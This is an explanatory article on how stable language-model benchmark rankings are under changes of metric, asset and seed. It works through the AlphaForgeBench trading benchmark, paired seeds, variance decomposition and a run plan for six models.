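# Testing whether a benchmark ranking of language models survives changes of metric, asset and random seed

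## What a benchmark ranking measures

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator gives the questions to several models and ranks the models by their average scores. Companies use these rankings to choose a model, and researchers use them to decide which methods to pursue. But the order can change if the evaluator scores the same answers with another metric, takes the questions from another subject or market, or just runs the test again, since a language model often answers the same question differently the second time. Testing a ranking means finding out how much of the order stays the same under these changes.

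Trading benchmarks are a good place to study whether a ranking holds up, because the metric, asset and random seed can all vary at once. An evaluator can judge a trading strategy by its profit or by its losses along the way, and can test it on any asset, such as a single stock or cryptocurrency. Chance affects the model's answers and sometimes the simulated prices too. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks of school science or programming, with the subject in place of the asset.

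### From scores to an order

A question is one task for the model (papers also call it a query or an item), and a run is one complete attempt at a question or a set of questions. Runs differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random choices, so reusing the seed repeats the sequence. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed does not remove all the variation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as causes alongside random sampling, and criticizes evaluators for often treating models as deterministic.

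Write $s_{m,q,r}$ for the score of model $m$ on question $q$ in run $r$. With $Q$ questions and $R$ runs of each, the model's average is

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}s_{m,q,r}\right)$$

The inner sum averages over runs of one question and the outer sum over questions. Sorting the models by $\bar{s}_m$ gives the ranking.

The formula gives every question the same weight, whereas *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) weights questions by how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Its ranking and the equal-weight ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.958 (1 means identical orderings) and shared 19 of their top 20 models. But the method gave no weight to 2,589 questions, about a fifth of the total. These were hard, with a mean accuracy of 17.1% against 64.5% for the rest, and models that did well on them tended to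 have slightly lower general ability as the method estimates it. Some models whose equal-weight rank depended on unusual success on these questions moved down.

A ranking also omits the size of the gaps between scores. Averages of 80, 60 and 40 produce the same ranking as averages of 61, 60 and 59, though small chance differences could reorder only the second set. Similarly, a new benchmark can rank models just as an established one does while shifting or compressing all their scores. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build benchmarks, therefore includes a "spread ratio" as well as a check of the order. A ratio near one means that the new benchmark separates the models about as widely as the old one, and a lower ratio means that it separates them less.

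### One question, one run

Suppose three models answer four questions, with ten points for a perfect answer. Model A comes first, B second and C third.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average | Average with a different Q1 | Average after A repeats Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.25 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.75 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.50 |

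A leads only because of its score on Q1. If the evaluator had chosen a different first question, on which all three models scored 5, the ranking would reverse to C, B, A. A would also drop from first to last if it answered the original Q1 again and scored 6 instead of 9, with no change to the models or the test.

A ranking can be unstable even on a benchmark with far more than four questions. With several hundred, one score barely moves an average, but the gaps between models that evaluators try to measure are often small too.

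### What the average estimates

A model's average score on a benchmark can estimate either of two quantities. The first is the model's expected score on exactly these questions, which the average would approach if an evaluator ran them repeatedly. The second is its expected score on all questions of the same kind, including those nobody has written yet. If $\mu_{m,q}$ is the expected score of model $m$ on question $q$, the first quantity is $\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\mu_{m,q}$, taken over the benchmark's $Q$ questions, and the second is $\mathrm{E}_q[\mu_{m,q}]$, the mean over questions drawn from that kind.

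Extra runs give a more precise score on the questions in the benchmark, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having drawn those questions and not others. A precise score on fixed questions may be enough for a firm whose work consists of the same 200 standard letters. Most leaderboard readers want to know how a model would score on all questions of that kind, so the evaluator has to define the kind and choose questions that represent it. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) takes this condition from the theory of school testing, which holds that a score has meaning only as far as the tasks represent the domain. The paper presents its own scores as evidence of observed performance and does not claim that they establish underlying competence.

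### Repeating, generalising, reflecting ability

People who call a ranking reliable may mean that it repeats, that it generalises, or that it reflects ability. A ranking repeats if running the test again with the same questions and settings gives the same order. It generalises if the order also holds on new questions or, in trading, on other assets and in other years. It reflects ability if the top models rank highest because they are better at the task the benchmark is about. In the table, A's second attempt at Q1 contradicts the claim that the ranking repeats, and the different Q1 contradicts the claim that it generalises.

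Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores as a mixture of memory of the questions, answer options and online discussion of them, generalisation from similar training examples, and reliance on surface patterns in the wording. The paper compares a model that met the benchmark in training to a student who received the question paper before the exam. Such a student would come top at every resit, and also in new exams that drew on the same leaked pool of questions. The ranking would be repeatable and would generalise within the pool, but it would be little evidence of who understands the subject.

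### AlphaForgeBench

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes all three claims about a single ranking. In this benchmark, six language models write trading strategies as code, and the benchmark measures how much each strategy would have earned on past prices. Newer models have since overtaken these six, so the results are now useful mainly as a worked example of ranking.

The benchmark has two sets of questions. For the larger set, the researchers collected 3,176 trading strategies from brokers' reports, investment platforms, academic papers and open-source projects, and kept the 633 that trade one asset at a time. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the strategies from the documents, and GPT-5.2 rewrote each as a short request in English. Both models are also among those being tested. For the smaller set, GPT-5.2 wrote 270 new questions at three levels. Questions at the lowest level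 give every rule and number, such as buying when a certain momentum indicator drops below 30. Those at the middle level leave some of the numbers to the model, and those at the highest level state only an investment goal. Each level has 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard questions.

Every model gets the same prompt for a question, with the request, the format of the price data and a list of technical indicators that the code may use. It answers each question in five independent runs. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 for the real-world questions, and ran the constructed ones at both 0.7 and 0. That comes to 35,190 strategies. (One line of the appendix mentions a single answer per question, but the totals fit only five.)

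Each strategy then goes through a backtest, which runs it on past prices to see what it would have earned. The seven assets are Bitcoin, Ether and the shares of Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, with daily prices from the start of 2021 to the end of 2025. Each day the code uses up to 300 days of history to determine whether to hold the asset or cash. It cannot borrow or bet on a fall in the price. A model's average on the real-world questions therefore includes up to 633 × 5 × 7 = 22,155 backtests, all of which use the same seven price histories.

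### Why code replaced buying and selling

In most earlier trading benchmarks, a model decides step by step whether to buy, hold or sell. Zhang and colleagues gave up this format because the same model traded very differently from one run to the next on the same prices, even at temperature zero.

They trace the instability to how the models make decisions. A model judges each day's prices afresh and has no lasting memory of why it bought. Because prices move continuously but the model chooses between only three actions, a tiny change in an indicator can switch its choice from buying to selling. Picking the most reasonable action for today also differs from earning the most over years, after costs. Small differences then accumulate, because one different trade early on changes what the model holds afterwards.

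Once a model has written a trading program, the same prices always lead to the same trades, so all the randomness lies in the writing. Zhang and colleagues concede that having models write programs changes the ability under test from choosing actions one at a time to designing a complete set of rules. So even a perfectly stable ranking of models as strategy writers would not make their ranking as direct traders any more stable.

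The paper is inconsistent about transaction costs. The main text gives a cost of 0.001, or 0.1% of the value of each purchase or sale. The appendix gives zero, with the justification that costs would make the results reflect how often a strategy trades as well as the quality of its signals. A strategy that moves its whole capital in or out 100 times a year would lose about 9.5% of its value annually to a cost of 0.1%, since $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$. If some models' strategies trade more often than others', the ranking could depend on which cost the researchers used.

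### Six metrics

In the formulas below, $r_t$ is a strategy's return on day $t$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean of its daily returns over $T$ days, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The risk-free rate, $r_f$, is the daily return on an investment with no risk. $V_t$ is the value of the portfolio on day $t$, and $P_t$ is its highest value up to that day. The formulas use $N = 252$, the usual number of trading days in a year, to convert daily figures to annual ones.

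| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | Compound growth per year | $\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+r_t)\right)^{N/T}-1$ | Higher |
| Volatility | How widely returns swing, per year | $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ | Lower |
| Sharpe ratio | Return above the risk-free rate, per unit of swing in either direction | $\dfrac{\bar{r}-r_f}{\sigma}\sqrt{N}$ | Higher |
| Sortino ratio | The same, counting only returns below the risk-free rate as risk | $\dfrac{\bar{r}-r_f}{d}\sqrt{N}$, with $d=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\min(r_t-r_f,0)^2}$ | Higher |
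| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall from a peak | $\max_t \dfrac{P_t-V_t}{P_t}$ | Lower |
| Calmar ratio | Annual return per unit of maximum drawdown | Annual return ÷ maximum drawdown | Higher |

A portfolio that goes from $100 to $120, falls to $90 and ends at $130 has a maximum drawdown of 30/120, or 25%. If its annual return is 10%, its Calmar ratio is 0.4. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 0.05% on an average day, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

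The appendix gives a slightly different formula for the Sortino ratio from the usual one given here. It multiplies by $\sqrt{N}$ in the numerator and again inside the downside term in the denominator, so the two factors cancel and leave a daily ratio. The published Sortino values are far too large to be daily ratios, and they fit the usual formula. The slip would not affect the ranking, because multiplying every model's score by the same positive number does not change the order.

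### The published ranking

The project page, FinBrain Lab's *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), gives these averages for the 633 real-world questions, sorted here by Sharpe ratio.

| Model | Sharpe | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Calmar | Sortino | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.449 | 17.1% | 17.4% | 1.411 | 0.767 | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.388 | 14.2% | 13.8% | 1.504 | 0.648 | 18.9% |
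| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.378 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 1.456 | 0.636 | 18.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.366 | 13.5% | 14.2% | 1.396 | 0.618 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.342 | 12.3% | 12.2% | 1.534 | 0.575 | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.329 | 11.6% | 11.4% | 1.575 | 0.548 | 15.5% |

The Calmar column averages the ratios of annual return to drawdown for individual strategies, which is why it does not equal the average annual return divided by the average drawdown in the same row.

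The standard deviation of each model's Sharpe ratio is between 0.262 and 0.279, more than twice the 0.120 gap between the first and last averages. It describes how much single results vary across questions, assets and runs, so it makes the ranking look less reliable than it is. An average over thousands of backtests varies much less than a single result, though how much less depends on how independent the results are.

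Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by 0.061 on the Sharpe ratio, and Gemini 3 Flash leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.010, but each gap counts as one place in the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues divide the models in the table into three groups by return: Gemini 3 Pro alone in front, then Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the rest. They report that scores vary far less between runs of one question than between questions, and conclude that the differences in rank reflect "genuine capability gaps rather than generation noise". They also report that the order holds across all seven assets. A small spread between runs is the right kind of evidence that a ranking repeats, but the paper also infers a difference in capability, which is a further step.

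The paper states that the "model ranking is preserved across all six metrics", but in its table Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on annual return and last on drawdown, and elsewhere it describes the return and risk rankings as inversely correlated. The statement seems to mean that one model leads on all the return measures and another leads on all the risk measures.

Zhang and colleagues similarly report that the same ranking recurs on the 270 constructed questions, and it nearly does. At a temperature of 0.7, the top four models by Sharpe ratio keep their places, while DeepSeek V3.2 (0.424) and GPT-5.2 (0.417) swap fifth and sixth. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.2 moves up again, past Grok 4.1 Fast. No model's Sharpe ratio changes by more than about 0.01 between the two temperatures. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe the results as near-identical, but these small changes are enough to alter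 the order in the lower half of the table.

Zhang and colleagues also treat the agreement between the two sets of questions as a check against bias, since a quirk of the constructed questions should produce a different ranking. But GPT-5.2 worded the questions in both sets, so the check would miss any advantage that its phrasing gives one model over another, because that advantage would appear in both rankings.

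## Giving every model the same questions, market paths and seeds

All six models in AlphaForgeBench answered the same questions, and their strategies traded on the same seven price histories. If one model had faced harder questions or a falling market, its lower score could have come from bad luck alone. Sharing the test conditions rules out this explanation and usually makes the measured gap between two models more precise. The gain in precision depends on which conditions the models share, because only some kinds of randomness affect every model alike.

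### What to fix, vary and share

An evaluator should vary the factors being tested, such as the sampling of answers or the path of the market, and keep everything else fixed, including the wording of the questions, the format of the price data, trading costs and the scoring code. The evaluator must then choose whether to give every model the same values of the varied factors. It helps to change one factor at a time. If a second test uses new stocks, new questions and newer versions of the models, any of these could explain a change in the ranking.

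Whether to give every model the same prompt is harder to decide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to score all outputs by the same criteria but leaves them more freedom in how they obtain those outputs. Identical prompts show how models respond to the same instructions, though the wording may suit one model better than others. Prompts tuned to each model come closer to showing what it can do at its best. Evaluators who tune prompts should do so on questions outside the final test, and the network counts failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It also seems fair to spend the same effort on tuning for each model.

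### The variance of a difference

Let $A$ and $B$ be the scores of two models on a randomly chosen question, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. For the difference between the two scores,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(A-B)&=\mathrm{E}\left[\big((A-\mu_A)-(B-\mu_B)\big)^2\right]\\&=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)\end{aligned}$$

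The second line comes from expanding the square. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=\mathrm{E}[(A-\mu_A)(B-\mu_B)]$, is positive when the two models tend to do better than their own averages on the same questions. If each model had its own random set of questions, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, only A is right on 10, only B is right on 5, and both are wrong on 35, so A scores 60% and B 55%. The variances of their scores on a single question are $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ and $0.55\times0.45=0.2475$. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference would be the sum, 0.4875. The five-point gap would then have a standard error (the expected size of its chance error) of $\sqrt{0.4875/100}$, or 7.0 points. With shared questions, the covariance is $0.50-0.60\times0.55=0.17$.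 Subtracting twice the covariance reduces the variance to 0.1475 and the standard error to 3.8 points. To get the same precision with separate sets, the evaluator would need about 330 questions for each model.

When both models have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. The table applies this range to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them. The third column gives 1.96 standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a larger gap about one time in 20.

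| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed | Questions per model for the same precision without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 points | 10.8 points | 164 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 points | 9.1 points | 234 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 points | 7.7 points | 328 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points | 547 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analyzes the same benchmark and gets 11 points without pairing and 8 with it, which matches a correlation of about 0.5. A correlation near this level seems to be typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is close to the variance of one model's score. For two models with equal variances, this happens when the correlation is 0.5.

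Sharing questions makes the estimated gap between two models more precise only if the analysis pairs their scores by question. Wang points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave each model a separate margin of error of around 7 points. Readers who combine two such margins as if the models had answered different questions will dismiss some real differences. They can't correct this from averages and standard deviations, because the covariance depends on the scores for individual questions. An evaluator therefore needs to keep those scores, and preferably publish them.

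### Pairing by seed

The same algebra works for simulations, with the seed in place of the question. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, considers two alternatives, 1 and 0, in a simulation where the seed $s$ determines all the random events. If $Y(1,s)$ and $Y(0,s)$ are their results, the aim is to estimate the average difference

$$\Delta=\mathrm{E}_s[Y(1,s)-Y(0,s)]$$

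An independent design runs each alternative on its own list of $n$ seeds, while a paired design runs both on the same list. Both designs give an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Sharma's theorem relates their variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{pair}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{ind}})-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y(1,s),Y(0,s)\big)$$

The paired estimate is an average of $n$ independent differences, so its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(Y(1,s)-Y(0,s))/n$. Expanding this gives the variance of the independent design minus a covariance term. Pairing therefore reduces the variance exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that seeds good for one alternative tend to be good for the other.

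Sharma also expresses the gain as an effective number of runs, $r_{\text{eff}}$, the number that an independent design would need to match a paired design with $r$ runs in total. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two results and $\rho$ is their correlation across seeds, then

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{r}{1-k\rho},\qquad k=\frac{2}{\sigma_1/\sigma_0+\sigma_0/\sigma_1}$$

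When the two standard deviations are about equal, $k$ is close to 1 and the formula is approximately $r/(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.5 then doubles the effective number of runs, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

Sharma tested this in TaxAI, a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy by trial and error. One version of the government could also pay every household a basic income. Sharma trained and evaluated both versions on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in total. When the government's goal combined high output with low inequality, the basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth by an estimated -0.039. (The coefficient is 0 when everyone has equal wealth and approaches 1 when one household has it all.) The paired 95% confidence interval ran from -0.052 to -0.027, and the independent one from -0.097 to 0.018. Only the paired interval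 excludes zero, so only the paired analysis gives clear evidence that inequality fell.

Both intervals come from the same 44 runs, so they have the same centre. An analyst who ignored which results shared a seed would report the wider one. A new experiment with separate seeds would probably also have given a different estimate.

The correlation was 0.963, so the approximate formula gives about 1,190 effective runs. The widths of the two intervals imply about 930, which would be expected if the standard deviations differed slightly. By either estimate, pairing greatly improves precision. But the experiment still covered only 22 seeds, and pairing can't add any rare kind of economy that didn't occur among them.

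Sharma attributes the high correlation to the seed, which steers the government towards one of a few types of tax policy, while the basic income changes only the details. Output per person fits this explanation well, since with the combined goal, the typical gap between the two versions on the same seed was only about 6% of the variation across seeds. Pairing doesn't always settle the question. When the government aimed only for high output, the correlation for wealth inequality was 0.681, and the paired interval, from -0.054 to 0.006, still included zero.

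### When pairing gains nothing or does harm

If the correlation is zero, the paired and independent estimates have the same variance. Sharma treats pairing as having no downside in this case, but it has a small one when there are few seeds. A paired analysis estimates the noise from $n$ differences, whereas an independent one can use all $2n$ scores. The t-distribution therefore gives a paired interval that is about 3% wider with 22 seeds and 20% wider with five.

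Pairing makes a comparison less precise when the two strategies' results are negatively correlated. For example, a steady rise in prices helps a strategy that follows trends and hurts one that bets on reversals. With a correlation of -0.5 and equal variances, pairing increases the variance of the difference by half and the standard error by 22%, so the paired interval is wider but still valid. The greater risk is that an analyst shares the paths but uses the formula for independent runs, which makes the interval too narrow.

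The correlation can also differ between metrics, so a pilot should estimate it for each metric in the ranking. A ranking of six models involves 15 pairs, and a few negative correlations among them would rarely justify giving each model its own market path, because one model could then do better by luck of the path it received.

Two runs with the same seed can also end up using different random numbers for the same event. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in disease simulations in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. ("Common random numbers" means using the same random draws to compare alternatives.) Whenever the simulation needs a random number, it takes the next one in the seed's sequence. Once one run takes an extra number, every later number is used for a different purpose. This could happen in a simulated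 market where a random draw determines whether an order goes through. If model A places an order on day 3 and model B does not, A's order uses the number that sets the next price in B's run, and the two models face different prices from then on.

The solution is to give each kind of decision its own random-number sequence and restart it from a known position at each time step. In a simulation of a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, Klein and colleagues compared this method with a single sequence that started from the same seed. When the programme reached 10% of women, the method reduced the standard error of the difference in maternal deaths by a factor of 6.2. At 90%, the factor was only 1.75, because a bigger programme changes more lives and leaves the two simulations with less in common.

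### Two meanings of "the same seed"

In a simulated market, the same seed produces the same prices. If prices crash on day 40, they crash for every model, and subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the effect of the crash only to the extent that it affected both equally. Suppose one strategy keeps 90% of its money in the market and another keeps 30%. A 20% rise earns them 18% and 6%, putting the first 12 points ahead, while a 20% fall puts it 12 points behind. Sharing the path still helps here, but the gap depends heavily on which path was used.

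A language model's seed sets the random numbers used to pick each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose each number falls between 0 and 1. Model A gives "buy" a probability of 0.6, so it picks "buy" for any number below 0.6. Model B gives "buy" a probability of 0.5 and picks "hold" for numbers just above that. If the number is 0.55, A buys and B holds. The two answers then continue from different words, so the next random number applies to unrelated choices. Models from different companies also usually divide text into different tokens, so the tenth number may apply at a different point in the sentence. Wang therefore warns that fixing the seed "only works on the exact same model".

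Models that closely resemble each other are an exception. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave each possible token the same random bonus in both models and had each model pick the token with the highest total of log-probability and bonus. This leaves each model's distribution of answers unchanged but makes similar models more likely to pick the same token. It reduced the number of samples needed for a given precision by 40% for two small Llama models on computer science questions, and by up to 75% for the most similar models. For very different models, the models' results were essentially uncorrelated. The method also needs a shared set of tokens and access to the models' probabilities. It therefore suits a company comparing two versions of its own model better than a public leaderboard.

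Sharing randomness this way doesn't change any model's expected average score, but it can change its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer. Benz and colleagues give an example in which three models have a 40%, 48% and 50% chance of giving the better answer to one question, and a 100%, 90% and 89% chance on another. The third model has the highest win rate and the first the lowest when the models are sampled independently, but the first has the highest when they share randomness, because many lucky wins become ties. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also notes that what a pairwise judge measures can depend on how the evaluator links the models' random draws.

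Reusing one sampling seed for every question is a mistake even with a single model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that when all the multiple-choice questions in a run had the same seed, a draw that favoured the letter B favoured it throughout the run. Questions with the same correct letter then tended to be right or wrong together, although nothing about the model's knowledge linked them. Ali found no such pattern in twelve sets of runs where each answer had its own seed. The problem may not show in the total number of correct answers, so it is safer to give each answer its own seed from the start.

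Some tests involve both kinds of seed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for AI products that runs on fixed rules, with language models playing the companies. In such a simulation, a shared seed can repeat the market's random events, but sampling on a provider's servers remains a separate source of noise.

### Repeatability that fails or is only apparent

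Answers still vary at temperature zero because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which then affects the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying server load as the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling, so the arithmetic needs a separate fix. Software can keep the arithmetic the same, with an overhead of about 34% according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but evaluators can install it only on servers they run themselves.

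The remaining variation can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task, ten times each on 500 software problems. At temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Another agent averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. A ranking at temperature zero may therefore differ from the ranking at the settings people use.

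The model itself can also change during a test. The International Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different capabilities or alter its configuration, and it advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and all settings. If the version changes partway through, the evaluator should treat the old and new versions as separate models and run the whole test on one of them, because an average across both would not accurately describe either version's performance.

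Some evaluation software creates the opposite problem by saving each answer and returning the saved copy when it receives the same request again. Five "runs" are then one answer copied five times, and a model that solves a question half the time appears to solve it always or never. Long answers that match word for word at a temperature of 0.7 are a strong sign of this. The evaluator can turn off the storage or label each request with its run number in the software's records, so that a new run never retrieves an old answer.

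The evaluator needs to set a rule for scoring failed runs before the test begins. Suppose A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and runs out of time on ten others, while B answers 63 correctly. If the evaluator drops the ten unfinished questions for A alone, A's score rises to 60 out of 90, or 66.7%, which is higher than B's 63%. The comparison is no longer paired, because B is still scored on the ten questions dropped for A.

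*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about preferences, avoids this by counting incomplete answers as failures and reporting how many there were. In one set of 1,440 tasks, GPT-OSS-120B left 34 incomplete and scored 82.7%. Dropping them would have raised its score to 84.7%. That is still below Claude-5-Sonnet's 87.5%, but an increase of that size could change the order of models with closer scores.

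A model's score should reflect its own failures but not the server's. If a connection breaks, the evaluator can repeat the request, up to the same limit for every model. If a model still has no result for a question or market path, the evaluator must remove that question or path for every model and should report the removal. A bad answer is not a reason to repeat a request, since that would give the model extra chances.

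In trading, a program that doesn't work has no obvious score. Scoring it as if it had held cash gives it a return of zero, which ranks it above a working strategy that loses money. It makes sense to report the failure rate separately and check whether a harsher penalty changes the ranking.

### A run plan for six models

Suppose six models write trading programs in response to 120 requests, and a simulator tests every program on 50 artificial market paths.

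| Part of the test | Number | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 120 | Same for every model |
| Runs per request | 5, subject to the pilot | A new sampling seed for each answer |
| Answers | 6 × 120 × 5 = 3,600 | No stored copies |
| Market paths | 50 | Same for every program |
| Backtests | 3,600 × 50 = 180,000 | Same costs and scoring code |

1. Write ten extra requests for a pilot and have each model answer them twice. Use the 120 results to find bugs, estimate the correlations and check that five runs are enough.
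2. Fix the model versions, prompts, settings, metrics and rules for failed runs. Write them down before anyone sees a result from the main test.
3. Generate the 50 paths, with one sequence of random numbers for prices and another for whether orders go through.
4. Divide the main test into five rounds. In each round, go through the 120 requests in a new random order and send each one to all six models at about the same time. If one model ran in March and another in April, a change at a provider would be hard to tell apart from a difference in ability.
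5. Repeat the ten pilot requests at the start of every round and after the last one. A sudden change in one model's answers suggests that its provider has altered something.
6. Save every answer, error and retry, along with the score of each program on each path.

To compare models A and B, the evaluator averages each model's five runs before subtracting. The third run of A has no special connection to the third run of B, because their sampling seeds are unrelated. For request $q$ and path $p$, the difference is

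$$d_{q,p}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}s_{A,q,r,p}-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}s_{B,q,r,p}$$

where $s_{A,q,r,p}$ is the score on path $p$ of the program that A wrote for request $q$ in run $r$. This gives 6,000 differences for each of the 15 pairs of models. They are not 6,000 independent pieces of evidence, since each request appears in 50 of them and each path in 120, and a standard error that ignored this would usually be too small.

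## Separating variation between runs from variation between questions

In the run plan, each of the six models answers 120 requests five times. An evaluator who can collect twice as many answers could run each request ten times or write another 120 requests. The better choice depends on how much of the noise in a score comes from variation between runs and how much comes from the choice of requests. Repeated runs let the evaluator measure the two amounts separately.

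### Two parts of the variance

For a single model, let $\mu_q$ be its expected score on question $q$, and let $\mu$ be the average of $\mu_q$ over all questions of the kind. The score in run $r$ differs from $\mu$ by

$$s_{q,r}-\mu=(\mu_q-\mu)+(s_{q,r}-\mu_q)$$

The first bracket depends on the question and the second on the luck of the run. Squaring both sides and averaging over questions and runs gives the variance of a single score. The product of the two brackets drops out, because the luck averages zero on every question. That leaves

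$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q(\mu_q)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_r(s_{q,r})\big]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}}$$

The inter-query variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$, is how much the model's expected score varies from question to question. The intra-query variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$, is how much its score on one question varies from run to run, averaged over the questions. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% and has a total variance of 0.25, all of it inter-query. A model that solves every question half the time has the same score and total variance, but all of the variance is intra-query.

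For an average over $Q$ questions with $R$ runs each, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}}{R}\right)$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term (the run noise), while extra questions shrink both terms.

### Estimating the parts

1. Average the $R$ scores on each question.
2. Compute the variance of the $R$ scores on each question, dividing by $R-1$. The mean of these variances over all questions, $W$, estimates the intra-query variance.
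3. Compute the variance of the $Q$ question averages, dividing by $Q-1$. Call it $V$.
4. Subtract $W/R$ from $V$ to estimate the inter-query variance.

The last step is necessary because the question averages differ partly by chance. An average of $R$ runs has a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}/R$ around its expected value, so $V$ overstates the inter-query variance by that amount. Adding questions doesn't remove the error, because every question contributes the same bias. Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, treating 1,000 answers per problem from each of two models as the truth. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimated inter-query variance of the difference between the models was typically wrong by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

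Some software, including Python's NumPy library by default, divides by $R$ instead of $R-1$ when it computes a variance. The amount to subtract from $V$ is then the mean variance divided by $R-1$, which gives the same number.

Step 2 requires more than one run per question. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in a prompt, used only one run for each version of each question. It therefore had to assume that run noise was negligible, and its measure of variation within questions includes any run noise there was.

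### A worked example

Suppose two models answer four questions three times each, with ten points for a perfect answer.

| Question | A's runs | A's mean | A's variance | B's runs | B's mean | B's variance | A's mean minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 1 | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Q2 | 4, 8, 6 | 6 | 4 | 7, 8, 6 | 7 | 1 | -1 |
| Q3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0, 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
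| Q4 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 5 | 1.5 | | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |

For model A, the intra-query variance $W$ is 1.5. Its question averages differ from their mean of 5 by 3, 1, -1 and -3 points, so $V=(9+1+1+9)/3=6.67$. Subtracting $W/3=0.5$ leaves an inter-query variance of 6.17, about four times the intra-query variance.

A's average of 5 has two standard errors because it can estimate two quantities. The standard error is $\sqrt{W/(QR)}=\sqrt{1.5/12}=0.35$ if the average estimates A's expected score on these four questions, and $\sqrt{V/Q}=\sqrt{6.67/4}=1.29$ if it estimates A's expected score on all questions of this kind. The second formula uses $V$ without the correction because random variation between runs also adds to the uncertainty of the average. The correction is needed only when separating variation between runs from variation between questions.

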